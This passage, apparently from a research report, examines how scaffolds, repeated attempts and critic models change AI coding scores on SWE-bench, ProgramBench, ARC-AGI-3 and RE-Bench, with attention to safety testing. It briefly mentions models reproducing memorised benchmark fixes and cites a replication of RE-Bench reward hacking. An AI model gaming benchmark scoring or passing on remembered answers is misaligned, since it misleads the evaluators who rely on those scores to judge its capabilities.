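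Where vendors do explain their methods, the top scores often depend on several attempts at each task and a way to choose among them. Wang's post on OpenHands gives the clearest account. The team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times on each task, at a temperature of 1.0 so that the runs would differ. A second model, called a critic, then chose among the patches. The team had fine-tuned the critic from Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

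To train the critic, the OpenHands team collected runs on other tasks and used unit tests to mark each final patch as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. They then passed this mark backwards through the run, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step, so an action ten steps before a successful ending received a value of about 0.90. The critic learned to predict these values, which let it estimate how likely a new run was to succeed without seeing the hidden tests.

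With five attempts, the score rose from 60.6% to 66.4%. Wang describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount, here roughly 2.5 points. Claude's weights stayed the same, and the team didn't need access to them. It did need a second model, practice tasks with tests, and enough money to run Claude five times per task.

A newer critic gave a larger gain when OpenHands (2026) tested it only on Verified tasks where at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. The critic picked a successful patch from eight attempts 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A perfect selector would score 100% on these tasks, so the critic closed a little over a third of the gap between random and perfect selection. The gain on the whole benchmark would be smaller, because selection can't change the result on tasks where every run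 succeeds or every run fails.

The critic could also save money by stopping as soon as an attempt looked good enough. Stopping early beat a random choice by 17.7 points and used 1.35 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts may therefore cost less than the limit suggests, if the selector can tell when an early attempt has succeeded.

Some high scores come from systems that combine several models. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports 65.4% for a system in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the main work and OpenAI's o1 chose among the results. The Stanford lab applied the CodeMonkeys selector to patches from existing top submissions and scored 66.2%, higher than any of those submissions alone. Users can build such systems from the models available to them, but the scores should not be attributed to any single model.

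### Gains over mini-SWE-agent

Other scaffolds can all be compared with the SWE-bench team's runs of mini-SWE-agent. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leaderboard entries to calculate how many percentage points fuller scaffolds added for three Claude models. The leaderboard entries labeled "Tools" use Anthropic's own scaffold.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
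|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent's score | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain with SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | – |
| Gain with OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | – |
| Gain with Anthropic's tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that fuller scaffolds help less as models improve. This is plausible, but the OpenHands figures overstate the decline. A gain of 13.6 points over 52.8% gives 66.4%, which is Wang's score for five attempts. With one attempt, OpenHands scored 60.6%, a gain of 7.8 points, so the extra attempts account for the other 5.8. If the entry for Claude Sonnet 4 used a single attempt, the gain with one attempt each fell from 7.8 points to 5.5. SWE-agent's gain on Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also come partly from extra attempts.

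Some of the remaining decline occurs because the newer model had fewer failures left to fix. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.2% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 35.1%. OpenHands with one attempt removed about 17% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer one's. Anthropic's tools removed 22% and 21% of those models' failures, and 17% of Claude Opus 4's. By this measure, the benefit of a better scaffold held up fairly well from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, although the share SWE-agent removed fell from 20% to 12%.

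The baseline is not neutral, because the SWE-bench team deliberately avoids tuning mini-SWE-agent for higher scores, and in early releases it set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed this. A team trying to get the most out of Claude would have tuned the scaffold and would not have set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's scaffold was also simple, with little more than a shell and an editing tool, yet it scored 10.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of this gap may exist because Claude was better optimised for Anthropic's scaffold, as Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others.

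The SWE-bench team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold, are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 reads commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling.

### Whether scaffolds matter as much as models

In June 2025, Brand and Denain claimed that scaffolds determine performance on Verified as much as the models' own abilities do. They said a good scaffold could add up to 20%, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-0528. The gain was about eight points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about ten for GPT-4o. It was much larger for R1-0528, for which DeepSeek reported 57.6% in Agentless, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools.

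Epoch AI's tools probably explain much of that difference. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such failure ended the run. Agentless doesn't use tool calls, so its lead of nearly 25 points may come mainly from avoiding these failures, which a tester could have noticed in the run records. Zhang and colleagues report a similarly extreme gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in a general-purpose scaffold on a small subset of Verified.

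Weak baselines inflate the estimated benefit of a good scaffold, but a developer can also mistakenly use a weak scaffold in a safety test. Developers can avoid this by reading failed runs and fixing obvious incompatibilities before release, which is much easier than predicting next year's best scaffold.

Hu and colleagues support Brand and Denain's claim with ranges from the leaderboard. Scores differed by 19.4 points between the best and worst scaffolds for one model, and by 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models in one scaffold. Both ranges depend heavily on their lowest score, so adding one bad scaffold would make scaffolds look more important, as adding one old model would for models.

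The choice of models to compare matters even more. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of these scores, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Among the best models of early 2026, changing the scaffold therefore made about twice as much difference (9.5 points) as changing the model (at most 4.9 points).

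Across model generations, new models account for more of the gain than scaffolds do. Guo and colleagues list Anthropic's tools at 49.0% with the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, released seven months later. No scaffold in this record came close to adding 24 points to the older model's score over the same period. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% with about 100 lines of Python, beating CodeStory's costly system of the previous December. Brand and Denain's claim holds fairly well for a choice among current models, but it overstates how much scaffolds have raised the score of an ageing one.

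### The bias towards successful entries

Teams choose what to submit, and few have a reason to publish a scaffold that made a model worse, so the leaderboards contain many successful designs and almost no failed ones. When dozens of teams work on the same benchmark, some of the highest scores will also be partly due to luck, even without counting the variation in a single agent's score between reruns.

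Martinez and Franch found a median score of 46.6% on Verified and a maximum of 76.8%. On Lite, the median was 32% and the maximum was 60.3%. Most of the gap between median and maximum reflects different models and dates, so it doesn't measure how much the best scaffold adds. It does show that the top scores can be far from typical, so one should not expect a newly written scaffold to match the best of a hundred entries.

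The best entry still helps a developer estimate what determined users might do with a released model, because those users can copy the strongest public scaffold and ignore the rest. The bias matters more when a researcher uses leaderboard gains to predict a typical improvement, or assumes that a design that worked on SWE-bench will work equally well elsewhere. Martinez and Franch (2025) found that no single architecture consistently led, which gives a programmer little guidance about what to build for a new kind of task.

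### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Verified contains bad tasks despite OpenAI's screening. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which means at least 16% of Verified is seriously faulty.

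The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the issue. One pylint task is to add support for Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond the issue. For example, a sympy task describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

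These faults should keep scores down, because a good engineer can't guess the missing requirements, but models can memorize them. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", which suggests that the model had learned the software's later history.

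OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, looking for details they could only have known from training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given only the task's ID.

The newest scores are hard to explain without some such knowledge. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026, which means it failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the roughly 82 tasks whose tests or descriptions OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed, the model passed at least 67 of those flawed tasks. A better scaffold could add at most three points to that score, so Verified can no longer measure much difference between scaffolds around the best models.

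Memorized answers are a less serious problem for the older same-model comparisons. Both sides use the same weights, so memorization alone would not make one scaffold beat another, but it could still distort the size of the gap. If a model has memorized where Django's maintainers made a fix, it has less need of good search tools, so those tools may help more on private code than the leaderboard scores suggest.

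OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Its checks had found fewer signs of remembered answers on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI retracted that recommendation in July 2026. The 9.5-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was measured on SWE-bench Pro, so it also comes from a benchmark that OpenAI no longer endorses.

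## Controlled experiments that swap only the scaffold

Leaderboard entries for the same model usually differ in more than the scaffold, because each team also chooses its own settings and number of attempts. In 2026 several groups ran cleaner tests by giving one model the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. On bug-fixing tasks, most swaps changed the score by only a few points, and one group showed that repeating an unchanged run altered about as many results as swapping the scaffold did. The differences were larger with some models and on tasks that require writing a whole program.

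### Seven models, three scaffolds and a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the most careful of these tests. They started from the problem that nearly all earlier comparisons ran each model only once in each scaffold. They cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A three-point gain with a new scaffold may therefore be due to chance.

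Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold made more difference than repeating a run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and repeated many of the combinations with nothing changed. Claude Code and OpenCode provide tools for reading and editing files, send long instructions, and automatically shorten the history when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent has only a Bash tool, and its runs end when the history no longer fits in the context window.

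Liu and Han dropped eight Verified tasks whose tests need the internet and split the rest into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that OpenAI's screeners estimated would take over an hour, where a scaffold might matter most. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the other 447 tasks.

The agents also had no internet access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the human fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that found it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. With internet access, one scaffold could beat another merely by making the answer easier to find.

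The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model passed. When a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run of the same combination.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
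| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each scaffold was the best one for two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

On the larger set, comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models gives firmer results. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, and the interval excludes a difference of more than 2 points. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

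Overall scores can hide changes that cancel out, so Liu and Han also counted how many individual tasks switched between pass and fail. On the hard set, the median share of tasks that switched was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of scaffold, and 26% after a change of model. They also did not find tasks that one scaffold reliably solved and another reliably failed. With the two Qwen models, there were twelve cases in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of the two runs. The same scaffold solved it both times in five of those cases, and a different one did each time in the other seven.

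These tests can still miss real differences. Two runs on the hard set have different outcomes on only about six of the 45 tasks, and only those six can show which scaffold is better. A true gap of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the test would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five. So a new scaffold could add three points to a particular model's score without Liu and Han being able to detect it.

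The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show that a single run can suggest a scaffold gain that is not significant over two runs. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

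### Where a swap did change the score

In the best-measured exception, Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 points lower on the larger set with OpenCode than with Claude Code, and 9.2 points lower than with mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han traced much of the gap to long responses. OpenCode limits each response to about 32,000 tokens, and the run ends if the model reaches that limit in the middle of its reasoning. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit.

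Raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits the explanation but is not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a user could recover several points by changing one setting.

OpenCode's largest lead over mini-SWE-agent was 14 points, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set over two runs. The 90% interval is 7 to 23 points, so some advantage is likely. But this is the largest of 21 differences, and the hard set has only 45 tasks, so the true gap is probably smaller. On the other 447 tasks, the model scored less than 2 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

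A model's settings can also change how much it depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han switched off extended thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard set. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose in the other two scaffolds by 2 to 3 points, a change within noise. With only two runs on each side, this is weak evidence that a fuller scaffold can make up for some missing reasoning.

### Similar scores at very different costs

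The scaffold had a clearer effect on cost than on pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5 on the same set, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

A scaffold with short instructions can still use many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, and 104 in Claude Code. Because the history grows with each step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

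Differences in how many tokens scaffolds use matter when a test has a tight token limit. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had scored almost the same in all three scaffolds, and counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The model's score was then 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The agents did not know about the limit and might have worked differently under a real one. Still, a developer that sets the limit too low in a safety test could record a lower score than the model would later get with a higher limit or a scaffold that uses fewer tokens.

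### Older and newer versions of one scaffold

Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from September 2025, a year older than the one in their main tests. The model passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks in the older version, compared with 35 or 36 in the newer one. The older version does not turn on extended thinking by default and cost less than half as much per task.

They cite a similar result from *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026). Over 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, a fixed model's score did not improve significantly, while its token use nearly doubled.

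These experiments come closest to measuring what a year of scaffold development adds, and both suggest that it adds very little, but neither settles the question. A test on 45 tasks could miss a gain of several points. Claude Opus 5 is also newer than the old version of Claude Code, whereas a safety tester needs to know how an old model would do in a future scaffold. Finally, developers of a commercial coding tool work partly on features that no benchmark measures, such as how the tool asks a user for permission, and a team trying only to raise a score would skip that work.

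### Repairing an issue and rebuilding a program

Hu and colleagues, who calculated the leaderboard gains over mini-SWE-agent, also tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and compared the scores on three benchmarks.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank as the Qwen models improved, from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1 and helped the middle models more, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it solved only two more tasks than mini-SWE-agent (34.3% versus 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complicated scaffold reliably and a strong one doesn't need it.

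They report no reruns, so the trend is less certain than it looks. In Liu and Han's first round of scaffold swaps, two runs disagreed on about 14% of tasks. If the same rate holds here, each gap measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The change in the gap from 6.0 to 2.67 points then has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly as large as the change itself. OpenCode's lead with the weakest Qwen model is probably real, but the narrowing could be due to chance.

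The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent receives a working program without its source code and has to rebuild it, often in tens of thousands of lines. On a sample of 70 tasks, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The stronger models again benefited more on GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require an agent to complete a practical job using an existing repository.

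Hu and colleagues think the type of task explains the difference. Fixing an issue follows a familiar routine and usually changes a few functions, so a capable model can do it with just a shell. Rebuilding a program requires far more decisions, and a model needs some skill to use the extra tools and delegation that OpenCode offers.

### Adding one component at a time

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with five components they could switch on separately. They wanted to find out which parts of a fuller scaffold help. They tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, each scored by the share of tests the rebuilt program passes. The table gives the change in score from plain mini-SWE-agent, in percentage points.

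| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Add structured file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Add task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Add all five components | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Use OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Use Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

The structured tools let the model read, write, edit and find files without composing shell commands. A subagent is a separate session of the same model that starts with an empty history, does one job and sends a report to the main agent. The task-specific subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with that of the new version, and reviewed the work before submission. General subagents, with roles such as architecture design and code generation, lowered the scores. The other two components,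 a to-do list and a library of written procedures, gave smaller gains.

Extra activity alone isn't enough to raise scores. The general subagents increased the number of tool calls by 51% with Qwen and 83% with DeepSeek, but scores fell. The task-specific subagents also increased tool calls, but they directed the extra work at finding out what the original program does. When rebuilding the text-processing program jq, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In the full NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, where the model had stopped exploring too soon, the number of trials rose from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

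Context compression, a feature of most products, replaces older parts of the history with shorter versions. It made both Qwen and DeepSeek worse on a long task. Hu and colleagues think it deleted requirements and debugging information that the model needed later. The compressed runs were also shorter, falling from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen and from 142 to 54 with DeepSeek, so some of the loss may have come from stopping early.

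The gains on ProgramBench are the best evidence in these experiments that scaffolds still matter for strong models, but two design choices may have enlarged them. Hu and colleagues ran every model with thinking switched off, and Liu and Han's test with Qwen3.6 suggests that this can put mini-SWE-agent at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues also designed the task-specific subagents for ProgramBench and describe no separate set of tasks for developing them. This second concern doesn't apply to OpenCode and Claude Code, which are general products and raised scores even more.

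Programmers who know what kind of task they want done can also write specialised subagents. A released model could therefore gain several points on a long project once someone has worked out a good procedure for that project, although the procedure may not help much on the next one.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

A safety tester that uses its own scaffold needs to know whether that scaffold lacks something commercial ones provide. METR published a check of its scaffold in February 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

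METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

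Neither product had a clear advantage. METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the answer for each one to show how much it depends on chance. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better for GPT-5, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

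The records show some reasons why the products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to its plan after the solution had turned out to be poor. In one task that allowed only a few queries, the model used most of them in an automated script that never printed the answers. Programmers usually supervise these products as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

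METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. METR calls its adaptations of the two products rough and expects small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, to bring moderate improvements. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit Codex better, but it doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon.

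A doubling would be a large gain in a safety test, so that last remark still allows for a sizable one. The two bootstrap figures show only that the products were not clearly better, which doesn't exclude a moderate gain. Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR was comparing each product with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. A tester who used the same scaffold for every model might have found a larger gap.

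### Results on newer benchmarks

*SWE-Serve* avoids the saturation problem, because even the best models fail a quarter of its tasks. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) built its 53 tasks from recent changes to SGLang, a program that runs language models for many users at once. The median reference solution changes 553 lines in seven files, far more than a typical SWE-bench fix. The researchers ran the two best models three times in mini-SWE-agent and three times in each developer's own scaffold.

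Neither model scored higher in its developer's scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. Claude's 5.7-point gap is about three tasks, so it is weak evidence that Claude Code is worse. But it gives no reason to think a commercial scaffold would have added much.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open models on the remaining 642 in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and Kimi K3's by 1.7. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied by 7.5 points, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. Inkling scored 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent, which is simpler than Pi, so something about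 Pi lowered its score.

Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in individual results each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%, while most of the rest is variation from run to run. The last two figures are small partly because results vary so much between single attempts. In terms of scores, a model typically differed from the three-model average by about 4 points, and a scaffold from the three-scaffold average by about 1.3 points. A better scaffold also had little room to raise the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already above 95%.

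*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), as summarised by Liu and Han, tested three commercial-grade scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Each combination ran only once, so luck could explain a good deal of even the 8-point difference.

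### Why the gains have shrunk

In 2024, SWE-agent's special commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite from 11.0% to 18.0%. Experiments from 2026 rarely show a gain that large on issue repair, even though programmers have had two more years to improve their scaffolds.

Noise explains part of the contrast. Some recent comparisons reported much larger gaps, but mostly from single runs, and some did not connect every scaffold to the benchmark equally well. Liu and Han point to *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), where five scaffolds around one model differed by 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap like that reflects the connection at least as much as the scaffold's design. But noise can't explain the original gain for GPT-4 Turbo, because six runs of SWE-agent stayed within 1.4 points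 of each other.

Saturated benchmarks also hide some gains. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's larger set in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than a few points. Saturation does not explain the small gains of models that still fail often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed about two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and gained only 0.6 points from OpenCode. According to Dan and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken, but that still leaves many that a better scaffold could have helped to solve. The quarter of SWE-Serve tasks that failed also left plenty of room for improvement.

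The most convincing explanation is that developers now train models on agent work, so the models can already do what older scaffolds had to do for them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 7.7 points lower without SWE-agent's edit command, although it could still edit files through the shell. When Liu and Han took away Claude Opus 5's editing tools in the same way, it passed 36 and 37 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 with the tools. The newer model evidently edits files well enough with ordinary commands. The explanation also fits the ProgramBench results, because developers have had years to train models to fix issues and much less time to train them to rebuild whole programs.

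Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), as cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. The leading models' training has apparently covered enough ways of working to carry over between scaffolds, since they do little or no better in their developers' own products. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code on the larger set and no higher on the hard tasks, and neither METR nor Williams and colleagues found that models did better in their developers' products.

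The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. The comparison in *DCAS* comes closest to testing it. Training made the models in that comparison depend more on the scaffold, but they had learned from only one scaffold. If the explanation is right, a scaffold is most likely to raise a released model's score on work the model was not trained to do, which may well include new kinds of AI research.

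The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret the results. mini-SWE-agent is small, but it keeps the loop and the shell, which accounted for more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's gain in 2024. Nearly all the 2026 experiments compare scaffolds that have both features. They show that a good simple scaffold provides most of the benefit on issue repair, but not that the model would do well without one.

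### A gap of 37 points on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gap between scaffolds comes from outside software engineering. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and, on the same day, 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

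This isn't a software task, and it's impossible to tell from the two scores which of the features made the difference. But the result is a counterexample to any general claim that strong models no longer depend on their scaffolds. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model fails more than a third of the benchmark.

Context management could plausibly cause such gaps, because a model can only use what the scaffold keeps in its context window. Liu and Han cite a smaller example from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), in which a package of context-management features nearly doubled a small model's score when its window held only 20,000 tokens. On SWE-bench, running out of context rarely changes the result. mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's much larger window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run, but the other two scaffolds, which shorten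 the history, solved only three of those 11.

Most bug fixes end before the history grows long enough to cause serious problems. A research project that lasts for days would produce far more text than any current context window holds, so the scaffold would have to drop some of it, and the losses on ProgramBench show that it can keep the wrong parts. The small gaps on SWE-bench are therefore only limited reassurance for developers testing models for long autonomous work, and they have good reason to try several ways of managing the history before release.

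## Best-of-k experiments on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven machine learning engineering environments. The agent can usually check its score while it works, so RE-Bench mostly avoids SWE-bench's problem of choosing among attempts. This makes it a good test of how much repeated attempts can add, but a less reliable guide to research that is harder to score.

### Seven environments with a visible score

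Each environment gives the agent a starting solution to improve and a function that scores the result. In one, the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). In another, it has to build a scaffold that gets a language model to solve programming contest problems in Rust. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

In the Optimize LLM Foundry environment, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication by a software engineer, lists the rules. The agent has four H100 GPUs and may change anything in its working folder, but it may not download new software. The finished script must still read the training data, train the model and save the new weights. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, so lower is better.

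The script must also produce nearly the same model as before. The scoring program adds up the absolute differences between the new weights and those of a reference model, and the total must stay below 5.3. An agent can legitimately save time by, for example, switching off activation checkpointing, which saves memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. The agent can find out within minutes whether each idea works.

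Raw scores in different units can't be averaged, so RE-Bench rescales them. The starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution written by a human expert gets 1:

normalised score = (agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

In tests by Google DeepMind, the script originally took 300 seconds and the human reference took 94. Scores are on a logarithmic scale where the original time scores 0 and the reference scores 1, so a version that takes 150 seconds scores about 0.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got the time down to 47 seconds and describes this as double the human baseline score. That is twice as fast as the reference, but it scores about 1.6 on the logarithmic scale.

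Beating the reference in an environment gives a score above 1, so one very good result can raise a model's average enough to hide failures in other environments.

### One long run or many short ones

A best-of-k experiment splits a fixed time budget into k runs. With eight hours, an agent can make one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs. Each run starts afresh, and only the highest score counts. The same rule can apply to people. The human result for 32 hours, for example, is the best of four eight-hour attempts. The budget covers the total working time of all runs, so an agent that does its runs in parallel may finish much sooner.

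Whether splitting a time budget into several runs helps depends on how quickly a single run stops making progress. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of reaching some target score in two hours. Four independent two-hour runs give it a 48% chance of reaching the target at least once, so a single eight-hour run is better only if its chance exceeds 48%. Splitting therefore helps an agent that gets stuck on a bad idea early, but not a person who is still learning about the problem in the sixth hour.

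METR's staff expected the RE-Bench environments to be far too hard for models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to joelbkr's post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. When the first results showed scores rising with the number of attempts, they assumed the curve would soon flatten. It did seem to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data it never quite flattened. Single runs by these early agents typically reached a plateau, so the continued rise came from starting again and keeping the best result.

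Best-of-k scores are a poor guide to a typical run. The best of eight runs has an even chance of scoring above about the 92nd percentile of single runs, since 0.917^8 ≈ 0.5. METR also converts its RE-Bench results into passes and failures. By that measure, o1-preview passed about 1% of the time and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 9%, so the median run of both early models was a failure, even though repeated sampling kept finding better solutions.

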